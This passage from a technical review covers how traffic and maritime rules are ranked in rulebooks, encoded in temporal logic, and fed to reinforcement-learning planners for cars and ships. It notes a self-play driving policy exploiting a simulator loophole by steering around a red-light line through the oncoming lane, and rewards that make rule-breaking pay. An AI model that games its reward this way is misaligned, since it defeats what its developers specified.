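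The order can be partial, so one rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may be left unranked relative to each other. In Wongpiromsarn's examples, collision avoidance ranks above the correct use of turn signals, while the safety of property and the safety of animals are not ranked against each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

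Censi and colleagues work through a blocked lane with four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: runs up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

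They rank "don't get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom, and then try both orders for the two rules in between:

- With lane keeping above clearance, the paths rank b, c, d, a. Paths b and c are both unblocked, so lane keeping decides between them, and only c crosses the boundary.
- With clearance above lane keeping, they rank c, d, b, a.

In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, the planner stayed in its lane to pass a stationary vehicle when two rules were ranked in one order, and crossed the lane boundary when the order was reversed. If neither rule ranks above the other, the two paths are incomparable and the implementer may choose either.

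### Minimum-violation planning

If every rule has a different priority, two outcomes are compared on the most important rule first, and on the next rule only if they tie. This is called lexicographic order, and a planner that looks for the best outcome under it is a minimum-violation planner. The idea predates its use with STL. Vasile, Tumova and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum violation scLTL motion planning for mobility on demand*, applied a related method to self-driving taxis whose customers' demands conflicted with the rules of the road.

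The obvious algorithm solves one optimisation problem per rule. It minimises the violation of the top rule, fixes that value as a constraint, minimises the violation of the next rule, and so on. This is slow with a dozen rules. It is also too sensitive, because a meaningless difference in the top rule outweighs a huge one in a lower rule. For example, violations of 3.005 and 100 count as better than violations of 3.006 and 2.

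Halder and colleagues replace the sequence with a single problem:

1. They compute each rule's violation from its STL robustness, using a version that also counts how long a violation lasts, because ordinary robustness depends only on the worst moment.
2. They round each violation to one of a few levels, so that tiny differences disappear.
3. They pack the levels into one whole number, giving each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule in the leading block.

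One example involves a broken-down vehicle, with collision avoidance ranked above progress and progress above lane keeping. Collision has levels 0 to 1, progress 0 to 6 and lane keeping 0 to 3. The combined score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
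| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The lane term is at most 3, so it cannot outweigh one level of progress, which counts 4. Lane and progress together reach at most 27, less than the 32 for a collision. An ordinary weighted sum needs tuning to preserve this ranking, but here the number of levels determines the weights. If lane keeping ranked above progress, the fourth trajectory would rank first and the car would stay behind the broken-down vehicle.

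The rounding also affects the ranking. Before rounding, the third trajectory beats the second because it makes slightly more progress. After rounding, the two tie on progress, and the second wins because it is better at lane keeping. A sensible driver would probably want this order, but whoever sets the levels therefore also sets part of the priorities.

The planner looks for a low-scoring trajectory by sampling many sequences of steering and acceleration, simulating them, and shifting and narrowing the search around the better ones over 20 rounds. Halder and colleagues tested it with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for comparing planners. It took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan, compared with 4.9 seconds for the older rule-by-rule method. The older method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, while in the rest the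 two methods found almost equally good plans. The failure rate is partly due to how they implemented the older method, which used the same sampling and discarded every sample that fell short on a higher-ranked rule. A solver built for constraints might fail less often.

In one junction scenario, the simulated car left its lane to let an ambulance through, returned, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The planner isn't ready for real roads. It plans 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds, so computing a plan takes longer than one step. It also assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity.

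### Ranking outcomes that are only probable

Real planners don't know what other people will do, and their own behaviour influences it. A car that slows down near a crossing makes it more likely that a pedestrian steps out. Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to this case by giving each rule a risk measure, which turns a spread of possible violations into one number, and a threshold:

violation used for ranking = max( risk − threshold, 0 )

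The choice of risk measure matters a lot if passing the broken-down lorry keeps enough clearance in 95% of predicted outcomes but comes 1 m too close in the other 5%, because somebody walks out from in front of the lorry.

| Risk measure | Risk | Result with a threshold of 0.1 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average violation | 0.05 m | acceptable |
| Value at risk (the level that 90% of outcomes don't exceed) | 0 m | acceptable |
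| Conditional value at risk (the average of the worst 10%) | 0.5 m | violation of 0.4 m |
| Worst case | 1 m | violation of 0.9 m |

The threshold lets lower-ranked rules affect the choice. Without it, a car would accept any delay for a trivial reduction in the risk of breaking the top rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting comparisons never form a cycle. If an alternative does better than the chosen trajectory on one rule, it must do worse on another rule that isn't lower in priority, so the developer can explain each choice.

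*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) develops an algorithm for computing the best choice that works even if the program can only evaluate the risks and not inspect their formulas. Wu and Lyu (2026) avoid a strict ranking in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*. They object that existing methods consider only the ego vehicle's interests when relaxing rules. When no plan satisfies all the STL rules, their planner works out the trade-offs between the road users' objectives. They also give a probabilistic bound on how often the plan breaks the rules. They tested the planner on two driving scenarios.

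### Three ships

Maritime law does not specify which rule takes priority when two conflict. For example, if the ego vessel is heading north and a ship 45° to its right is crossing towards the left, the ego vessel has to give way and turn at least 20° to starboard. If another ship, 45° to its left, is crossing towards the right at the same time, the ego vessel also has to stand on, for which Krasowski and Althoff allow a turn of at most 10°. The ego vessel cannot meet both requirements.

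The ego vessel can obey both rules if the ship on the left, which also has to give way, turns promptly. The ego vessel's duty to hold its course then ends, and it can still make its own turn within the 130 seconds that the crossing rule allows. If the ship on the left is slow, the ego vessel has to break one of the rules, and COLREGS doesn't specify which.

The encounter rules can't conflict when only two ships are involved, because Krasowski and Althoff prove that at most one of their four encounter types applies to a pair at a time. The proof doesn't extend to a ship that meets two others at once.

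A developer could resolve the conflict with a rulebook. Krasowski and Althoff's order, written for encounters with one other ship, ranks giving way above standing on. But a private ranking wouldn't help the captain on the left, who expects the ego vessel to keep its course. The ranking is useful only if other captains know it, so it has to come from the regulations.

This is why Krasowski and Althoff limit their guarantees to two vessels. They argue that formal verification for more than two is impossible without a clear specification. They also say that regulators need to close this gap before autonomous ships enter commercial service, and that researchers should work on extensions to COLREGS. Planners without such proofs have handled more vessels. Krasowski and Althoff cite one, based on model predictive control, that its developers tested in real-world experiments with two other vessels.

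### Time limits that fit together

Even two ships can have trouble if the numbers in the rules don't fit together. Krasowski and Althoff's rulebook contains an emergency rule that overrides the ordinary ones. The emergency check assumes that the ego vessel keeps its course and speed for the next 180 seconds, and it computes every position that the other ship could reach in that time. If the two overlap, the ego vessel has to start an emergency manoeuvre. Ordinary encounters begin up to 420 seconds before the predicted collision. A ship that uses all the time it has under the crossing rule gets this timetable:

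| Event | Time since the encounter began | Time left until the collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounter detected | 0 s | 420 s |
| End of the time for judging the situation | 60 s | 360 s |
| Deadline for the turn | 130 s | 290 s |
| Deadline for ending the collision course | 200 s | 220 s |

The last entry is 40 seconds above the 180 seconds that the emergency check covers. If developers cut the detection horizon from 420 to 300 seconds, a ship would have only 170 seconds left at the deadline for its turn, and the emergency rule would take over even though the ship had broken no rule. The true margin is smaller than 40 seconds because the check allows for the other ship accelerating or turning towards the ego vessel.

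An encounter can also begin late. Some of Krasowski and Althoff's artificial scenarios start with a ship 2,000 m from the point of closest approach and moving at up to 7 m/s, which leaves as little as about 286 seconds. At that speed, a ship that waited for the 130-second deadline would have about 156 seconds left, well inside the emergency range. Their system starts its manoeuvre as soon as it detects an encounter, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that it never arises. They tuned the parameters by hand and say this is necessary to keep the rules satisfiable.

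Checking one case is easy. In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle was driving at 30 m/s, 20 m behind a car at 25 m/s, and had 3 seconds to restore a safe distance. If the ego vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and the car ahead doesn't brake, the ego vehicle will be doing 24 m/s after 3 seconds. The gap will have shrunk to 14 m, but the required distance will have fallen to 8.9 m, so the ego vehicle complies.

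A general proof that the rules can be obeyed would have to show that, in every situation where a rule starts to apply, some manoeuvre within the vehicle's limits satisfies the rule, whatever the other vehicle lawfully does. Positions, speeds and steering inputs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many situations and manoeuvres, and testing a grid of them leaves gaps. Using an ordinary logic tool to check that the formula is satisfiable isn't enough either, because a ship that never meets another satisfies it. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that theorem provers could help, but they leave the proof to future work because the states and actions are continuous.

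### Who sets the order

In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the choice and ranking of rules determine which of two vehicles a car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when the vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead and move slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Its braking is limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 m to stop and will hit one of them. With a single rule that minimises the speed at impact, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. This ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but makes the impact harder.

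Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't make such choices. They want national or global regulations, written after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to settle the rest. Rulebooks suit this arrangement because a regulator can publish a partial order and a manufacturer can refine it. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference in the original: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. Inserting a rule higher up can overturn the regulator's choices. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

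An authority could also review individual decisions. Halder and colleagues intend their planner for cases where both the normal planner and an attempt to repair its plan have failed. Because the resulting manoeuvre is a deliberate rule violation, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. An operator would have very little time to decide in fast traffic, so operator approval seems more practical for a car stuck behind a lorry than for an imminent crash.

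The argument for learning the order of the rules from data is that driving customs vary from place to place and no legislature will rank 200 rules. Censi and colleagues consider some of the priorities good candidates for learning, along with values such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle. They keep the safety rules fixed at the top so that even malicious data can't weaken them. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a similar method, which learns a person's driving preferences within a given priority order of STL traffic rules. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor whose developers used hundreds of recorded lane changes to decide how far a car must drift sideways before it interferes with others.

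Data are a poor guide to ranking the highest-priority rules, because unavoidable collisions are rare and what people do in the last second before one is hardly a considered judgement. Recordings also contain a lot of unlawful driving, and a program that learned from traffic doing 80 mph in a 65 mph zone would rank the flow of traffic above the speed limit. Some developers deliberately allow slight violations. Manas and colleagues mention a formalisation that tolerates speeds 5% over the limit, to match how police enforce it.

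Most of the disputed rules are in the middle of the order, where safety doesn't determine which rule ranks higher and custom conflicts with statute. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such prioritised rules. Manas and colleagues expect that the industry may press for a legal standard of the "reasonable" automated vehicle. Courts would then decide afterwards whether a violation was justified.

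## Why a learner that explores freely breaks the rules

A program with a consistent, ranked set of rules can judge any trajectory, but a new learner seldom produces one that obeys them. Its neural network starts with random weights, so its first actions barely depend on the traffic around it. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes training a policy on a real vehicle while a person stood ready to take over. For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle's behaviour was highly random and the person took over often. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed the route on its own.

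The randomness matters more because the learner finds out which actions are unlawful only by taking them, and one bad experience isn't enough. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent carries out undesired actions multiple times while it learns. PPO with ε = 0.2 gives the learner no incentive to cut an action's probability by more than a fifth per round. At that rate, an action that starts with a probability of one in seven needs about 12 rounds to fall below 1%, and the learner keeps sampling it in the meantime.

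### A ship that steers at random

Rules with deadlines are harder still, because complying takes several actions that fit together. An invented illustration shows how much harder. Take Krasowski and Althoff's container ship and suppose that every 10 seconds it picks one of its seven turning rates with equal probability, much as an untrained policy would. Each pick changes the heading by 0, ±3.4°, ±6.9° or ±10.3°. (Their parameter table gives the smallest rate as 0.06 radians per second, but they must mean 0.006, since the next rate is 0.012.)

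The change from one pick has a standard deviation of 6.9°, which is the square root of the average squared change. The picks are independent, so their variances add, and the total change after n picks has a standard deviation of 6.9° × √n. After one minute, or six picks, that is about 17°. Counting the possible sequences of picks gives the chances of complying.

| What the ship has to do | Chance with random steering |
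| --- | --- |
| Stay within 10° of its course for one minute | 9% |
| Stay within 10° of its course for two minutes | under 1% |
| Be at least 20° to starboard after one minute | 13% |
| Be at least 20° to starboard at some step within 130 seconds | 37% |

A stand-on vessel that may turn at most 10° therefore fails within a minute about nine times in ten. A give-way vessel does better, with a 37% chance of turning 20° to starboard within its 130 seconds, but that figure overstates how well it follows the rule. The vessel is exactly as likely to turn 20° to port in that time, and after drifting 20° to starboard, it may drift back before the two ships are clear of each other.

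Random picks often turn the vessel to starboard, since three of the seven rates do so, but it needs several such turns close together. If it picked one rate at random and held it for 40 seconds, it would turn at least 20° to starboard 29% of the time, because two of the seven rates are fast enough. If it made four independent picks over the same 40 seconds, the chance would be 9%.

The penalty for failing also comes late. The learner picks 13 actions before the deadline, which allows about 97 billion sequences, and a single penalty at the end doesn't show which action was wrong. If the ship turns correctly at second 20 and turns back at second 50, the penalty at second 130 counts against both actions. The learner can tell the two apart only when it has good estimates of how promising each intermediate state is.

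A car can make the mistake that leads to a violation while it is still obeying every rule. Huang and colleagues describe a car overtaking a long lorry on a two-lane carriageway as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Their rule allows the car to be in the left lane until it reaches the sign. By then the lorry is blocking the right lane, so the car cannot avoid breaking the rule. Their policy can detect the sign from 100 metres away, which at 30 m/s leaves 3.3 seconds to finish passing or drop back. The car receives the penalty at the sign, well after it needed to act.

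### Violations during training

Some researchers report how the learner behaved during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), for example, lists the share of collision-free training attempts as a separate measure. That share was low in an earlier experiment by Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023). *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* describes how they trained a policy to change lanes among vehicles from drone recordings of a German motorway. They used a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of every action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It takes a random action instead with a probability that starts at 10% and ends at 0.1%.

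The policy could keep the car in its lane or move it left or right, while a separate controller handled the speed. Training ran for 1,500 attempts of 840 metres each, and an attempt ended early if the car collided or left the legal lanes. The penalty for either event was 20 to 100 points, depending on how far the car had got. On average, the policy lost 60.1 points per attempt for leaving the lanes and 10.65 for collisions. Since the penalty was at most 100 points, the car must have left the lanes in at least 60% of attempts and collided in at least 10%. A second learner, limited to lane changes that a set of logical rules had approved, never collided or left the lanes.

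The recorded vehicles couldn't react to the simulated car and sometimes drove into it, so it didn't cause some of the collisions. This can't explain much of the difference between the two learners, because the second trained under the same conditions, and it can't explain why the first car left the road.

Developers now often start RL from a policy that can already drive, which avoids the worst early behaviour. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) compared three RL methods on a policy that had first learned from expert demonstrations, and tracked violations of three UK Highway Code rules over 15 epochs (rounds of training) of RL. Violations fell over the first three epochs. Two of the methods then levelled off at violation rates of 10% to 35% on one rule, with frequent spikes when the policy lost compliance it had already learned. Keeping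 a safe following distance remained difficult for all three methods.

### Why more training may not help

More training helps most when the learner often meets the relevant situation and loses reward for misbehaving in it. Many traffic rules apply to situations the learner rarely meets. Krasowski and Althoff found critical encounters too rare in recorded ship traffic to train on, so they built 2,000 artificial scenarios. Even with these scenarios, the collision rate of their unprotected ship policies stayed near 5% during training.

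The second condition fails when breaking a rule raises the average return. Suppose that cutting across another ship's bow gains a policy 1 point by saving time, but in 1% of cases causes a collision that loses it 50 points. The expected loss is 0.5 points, so the policy still gains 0.5 points on average. Longer training will make it break the rule more reliably, because RL maximises the average return. A penalty for the violation itself changes the result only if it exceeds this average gain.

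Training also covers only some of the states that a vehicle will meet. Sharifi and colleagues tested their unfiltered policy on 50 runs in the usual direction of travel, and it never left the road, although it collided in 14 of them. When they tested it on the opposite carriageway, where everything is mirrored, it left the road in 33 of 50 runs because it had learned which way to steer in the usual direction but not how to adapt its steering to the road's layout.

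Finally, a policy that samples its actions keeps making occasional random choices however long it trains. If a ship policy gives unlawful turns a total probability of 0.1% at each step, 16% of attempts that run the full 170 steps will contain at least one unlawful turn. A developer can remove this source of violations after training by having the policy always take the most probable action, but the policy has to keep sampling while it is still learning.

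### Skilled drivers trained without hard rules

Breaking rules during training matters little in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. A developer could let the policy break any rule as often as it likes there and release only the trained policy. The best evidence for this approach comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from each other.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way, using PPO in a fast simulator, Gigaflow. They used no recordings of human driving and wrote no scenarios. Traffic rules appeared only in the reward, as penalties for running red lights and stop signs. They varied the reward weights between simulated drivers, so some drivers were likely to run red lights and a few would drive against traffic. The others had to learn to cope with them.

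After 100 million simulated steps, cars driven by the policy left their lanes and crashed when they had to merge at a lane closure. After a billion steps they mostly went forward without colliding, and after 100 billion they all got through reliably. The full run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The quoted cost was under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total.

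The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, which uses recorded real-world scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of the collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulation where every vehicle ran the same policy, set for safety, vehicles averaged over 3 million km between incidents.

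Other researchers have reached similar results. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes policies that learned from real-world traffic scenes to stay on the road, avoid collisions and reach a target. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to policies that drive from rendered images instead of lists of nearby objects.

Unlawful exploration can clearly produce a skilled driver, but it is less clear whether that driver obeys the rules, because an "incident" in the 3 million km figure means a collision or leaving the road. Running a red light without hitting anything doesn't count. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy with the Gigaflow method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put it in a real car. They then built test scenarios for individual rules.

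| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Turning, when the car starts in the wrong lane (128 scenarios) | One turn from the wrong lane |
| Two cars meeting where the side road has to give way (63 scenarios) | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk (64 scenarios) | The car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking over the crosswalk (same 64 scenarios) | The car drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15% |

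In the second result, the cars learned to share a junction without colliding, but not by following the law. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 scenarios. The reward contained nothing about giving way, so training did not encourage the policy to use the lines, even though a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

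On one set of test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the policy ran red lights at well over a hundred times Gigaflow's rate, even though running them carried a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of these violations. About 84% occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The other 16% came from a loophole in the training simulator, which represented a red light as a line across the car's own lane. The policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

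Scale may explain some of the gap. The network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. But Sisask and colleagues believe Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, and they don't know why it avoided the problem.

Another weakness of self-play is that copies of a policy can settle on habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for real-world use. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, reduced it by penalising the policy for straying from a model of human driving trained on only 30 minutes of recordings. Among recorded human traffic, the share of runs with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the share in which the policy left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. These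 figures don't measure compliance with traffic law either, although a policy that imitates people presumably picks up some of their habits, both lawful and unlawful.

### When exploration has to be lawful

The argument from simulation holds as long as learning ends in simulation, and whether it can end there depends on how well the policy transfers to the real world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world before applying techniques for that transfer. Sisask and colleagues had trouble transferring policies even between two simulators. Their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until they randomly varied how strongly the car responded to steering and acceleration during training.

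Transfer from simulation has worked at sea at least once. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a navigation policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a 17-ton vessel without further learning. An operator stayed on board, and the coastline and fixed obstacles were virtual, but the water, currents and other ships were real. The vessel reached its goals without a collision. A version trained without random variation in currents, sensors and commands steered in rapid oscillations, and another with no memory of recent observations steered erratically and collided. The trial supports training in simulation, since the successful policy did none of its exploring at sea, but it also shows that a policy that works in the simulator can easily fail on the water.

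A developer who finds such a failure may want to keep training on the real vehicle, where exploration can cause harm. In *From Learning to Mastery*, a person acted as the shield by taking over during the early steps. This is hard to do in traffic, where a takeover that comes half a second late may be useless. Starting from a good policy makes takeovers rarer but, as the Highway Code experiment showed, a policy can gain and lose compliance during fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) surveys ways to protect a pretrained policy while it keeps learning, including a separate recovery policy that prevents failures. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues consider hard guarantees essential for safety-critical training or fine-tuning in the physical world.

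Exploring only lawful actions can also save time in simulation, because the learner doesn't make thousands of attempts at manoeuvres it will never be allowed to use. Three experiments compared learners with and without a filter on their actions.

| Experiment | With the filter | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharifi and colleagues: attempts until the reward settled | 500 | 970 |
| *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025): attempts until higher rewards, in light traffic | 13,200 | 19,800 |
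| Cui and colleagues: training steps needed | about half | all |

The filters in these experiments mainly prevented collisions and driving off the road, so the savings might differ for a full set of traffic rules. The savings also matter less when a million kilometres of simulated driving costs under $5. Some unlawful experience is also useful. A car that has never been in the wrong lane hasn't practised getting out of it, and Gigaflow's drivers met red-light runners in training because real drivers will meet them too. So in a simulator, a developer can treat lawful exploration as a question of efficiency.

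Exploration on public roads and waters must obey traffic rules, because every exploratory action there is subject to traffic law and has consequences for people who never agreed to take part. This applies to the first training run on a real vehicle, to fine-tuning, to any learning that continues after release, and to a finished policy that still samples its actions at random. Exploration in simulation must also be lawful if the developer claims that the learner never breaks a rule during training.

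Exploration in a simulator doesn't have to obey traffic rules if the developer doesn't claim that it does, stops the learning before release, and shows separately that the finished policy complies. On a closed course with no other traffic, most traffic rules protect nobody, so the developer only needs to keep the vehicle from damaging itself or hurting the people running the test.

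## Putting the rules into the reward

In a simulator, a developer can let the learner break a rule and lower its score each time it does. The learner may still take any action, so Krasowski and colleagues call this a soft constraint. They report that most research on safe RL works this way. One advantage is that this method needs no model of the vehicle or the traffic, because the learner finds out from experience how much a violation lowers its score.

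The simplest way to put traffic rules into the reward is to choose the rewards and penalties by hand. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car receives a large penalty for a collision or a traffic violation and a moderate reward for a correct stop, such as at a red light. A needless stop brings a penalty equal in size to that reward, which keeps the car from becoming overcautious. The developers found the values by trial and error.

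Jothimurugan (2023) explains in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that designing a reward by hand gets harder as tasks grow, because the developer has to balance every part of the task in a single number and add indicators for the parts the learner has already completed. Deriving the reward from a temporal-logic formula removes some of this work. Developers can convert the formula into an automaton or use its robustness as the reward.

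### From a formula to an automaton

Most automaton methods follow four steps, which Jothimurugan lists as translating the formula into an automaton, combining the automaton with the Markov decision process, attaching rewards to the transitions, and running an ordinary RL algorithm. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Sadigh, Kim and colleagues used an early version for traffic control. They proved that it finds a controller that satisfies the formula with probability one, if such a controller exists.

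Take the rule "stop at the line before entering the junction". Let "stopped" be true when the car is standing still within 2 m of the line, and "junction" when any part of the car is past the line. The formula is

(not junction U stopped) and F junction

The first half forbids the car from entering before it has stopped. The second half requires the car to enter eventually, so a car that waits at the line forever doesn't comply.

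First, a standard program translates the formula into an automaton with four states. The last three columns give the next state, depending on which predicate is true.

| State | Meaning | Neither | "Stopped" | "Junction" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Approaching, hasn't stopped yet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | Has stopped, hasn't entered yet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Entered after stopping (accepting) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
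| 3 | Entered without stopping (violation) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In step 2, the program pairs the automaton state with the traffic state and gives both to the policy. In this example, two cars are approaching the junction.

| Moment | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching | 10 m away, 5 m/s, state 0 | 10 m away, 5 m/s, state 0 |
| Near the line | 1.5 m away, standing, state 1 | 1.5 m away, 2 m/s, state 0 |
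| Just before the line | 0.5 m away, 2 m/s, state 1 | 0.5 m away, 2 m/s, state 0 |
| Past the line | state 2 | state 3 |

Just before the line, both cars have the same position and speed, but only car A may drive on. A policy that received only position and speed would have to treat them alike.

The third step is to set the reward. *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reward of 1 for accepting transitions and 0 for all others. If the attempt ends when the car enters the junction, car A gets 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2, and car B gets 0. *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications* (Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) also gives a negative reward for dead ends like state 3.

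**Step 4: learn.** PPO or another standard algorithm trains a policy on the paired states.

For rules that apply forever, the automaton has no final state. It accepts a trace that visits certain good states infinitely often and certain bad states only finitely often. The learner earns a reward on each visit to a good state.

The rewards in this scheme are sparse. The car receives nothing until it has stopped at the line and then entered the junction, and until it does so by chance, the rewards give it no reason to stop. A developer can add rewards for partial progress, but this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the car receives 0.1 for every step in state 1. With γ = 0.99, standing at the line for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, ten times as much as entering the junction. Giving a single reward for the transition from state 0 to state 1 avoids this.

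Wang and colleagues change how the learner explores and leave the rewards unchanged. They count the transitions from each automaton state to the nearest accepting state, which here gives two for state 0 and one for state 1. In some of its exploratory steps, the learner then takes the action most likely to bring the automaton closer to acceptance, instead of a random one. In robot navigation tests, this method learned from fewer samples than ordinary random exploration did.

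Pairing also enlarges the state space. Ten rules with four automaton states each give about a million combinations (4¹⁰). A neural network needs only a few extra inputs to represent them, but the learner still has to encounter enough of them during training to behave well.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward with every transition. It has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state and a rule for setting the reward. The reward can therefore depend on what happened earlier, as long as the internal state records it.

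*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that some rules need this memory. In its example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can keep driving around or make a detour to the station, and the learner maximises its average reward per step over an endless drive. An ordinary reward function always gives the same reward for the same action in the same place. A car that visits once and then drives around for ever has the same long-run average as a car that never visits, because a single detour doesn't affect an infinite average. So no ordinary reward function can make only the compliant behaviour optimal. A reward machine can, by tracking whether the car has visited never, once or more than once, and giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

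Many traffic rules also depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the car has stopped, when a cut-in began or how far a ship has turned since an encounter started. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses reward machines to express such rules for motorway driving. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with STL in highway-env, a simple driving simulator whose original reward covers only speed and collisions. STL formulas, such as one for "a car is in front and too close", determine when the machine changes state.

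### Robustness as the reward

Robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula, seems to solve the problem of sparse rewards. A car that falls 1 m short of the safe distance scores better than one that falls 10 m short, so the reward reflects improvement even before the car complies with the rule.

One difficulty is that the reward can come late. Krasowski and Althoff's crossing rule allows up to 200 seconds for ending the collision course, so a program may need 20 more steps of traffic before it can compute the rule's robustness. The learner then has to work out which of its earlier actions affected the score. The score also depends on the whole trace, so the policy again needs some record of the past.

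Robustness also has flat regions, where better behaviour does not raise the score, because the score depends only on the smallest margin at the worst moment. If a car is 4 m too close to the one ahead and 0.5 m outside its lane, steering back into the lane does not improve its score. Under an "always" rule, nothing the car does later in the attempt can raise the score either.

Rewarding the learner with the margin at every step removes the delay, but it changes the objective to the sum of those margins. Over four steps, a car with distance margins of 10, 10, 10 and −4 m collects 26 points, while a car that keeps a steady margin of 5 m collects 20. Training would therefore reinforce the first car's behaviour, even though it breaks the rule. Capping the reward for positive margins would help.

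Averaging over attempts causes a similar problem. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) warn that maximising expected robustness can favour a policy that complies by a wide margin in a few attempts but violates the formula in many others.

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) found that robustness works poorly as the only reward. They trained policies with PPO to move a simulated point through regions in the order and at the times that ten STL formulas required. All the policies in this comparison received the time and a record of their progress as input.

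| Reward | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Plus a penalty for entering forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| Plus a reward for being close to the next region | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

### Choosing the times first

The full method is called temporal grounded policy optimisation. Meng and colleagues argue that STL is hard to learn mainly because its formulas leave the timing open. "Reach A within 160 steps and reach B within 160 steps" doesn't determine which comes first, so a program can't tell the learner where to go next. Their method first picks concrete times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120:

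1. It splits the formula into regions to reach or stay in and regions to avoid, with a variable for each open time.
2. It picks a value for each variable and sorts the subgoals by time.
3. It adds the time, the number of completed subgoals and a record of violations to the state.
4. It rewards the policy for approaching the current subgoal, completing it and finishing the whole task, and penalises it for entering forbidden regions.

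PPO trains a single policy, which takes the chosen times as input, and a critic network, which estimates the return. The program uses the critic to find promising times. During training, half of the times are random, 40% come from a search guided by the critic, and 10% come from the best earlier attempts. Using only the critic's search lowered the success rate from 80% to 54%, probably because the critic is unreliable early in training.

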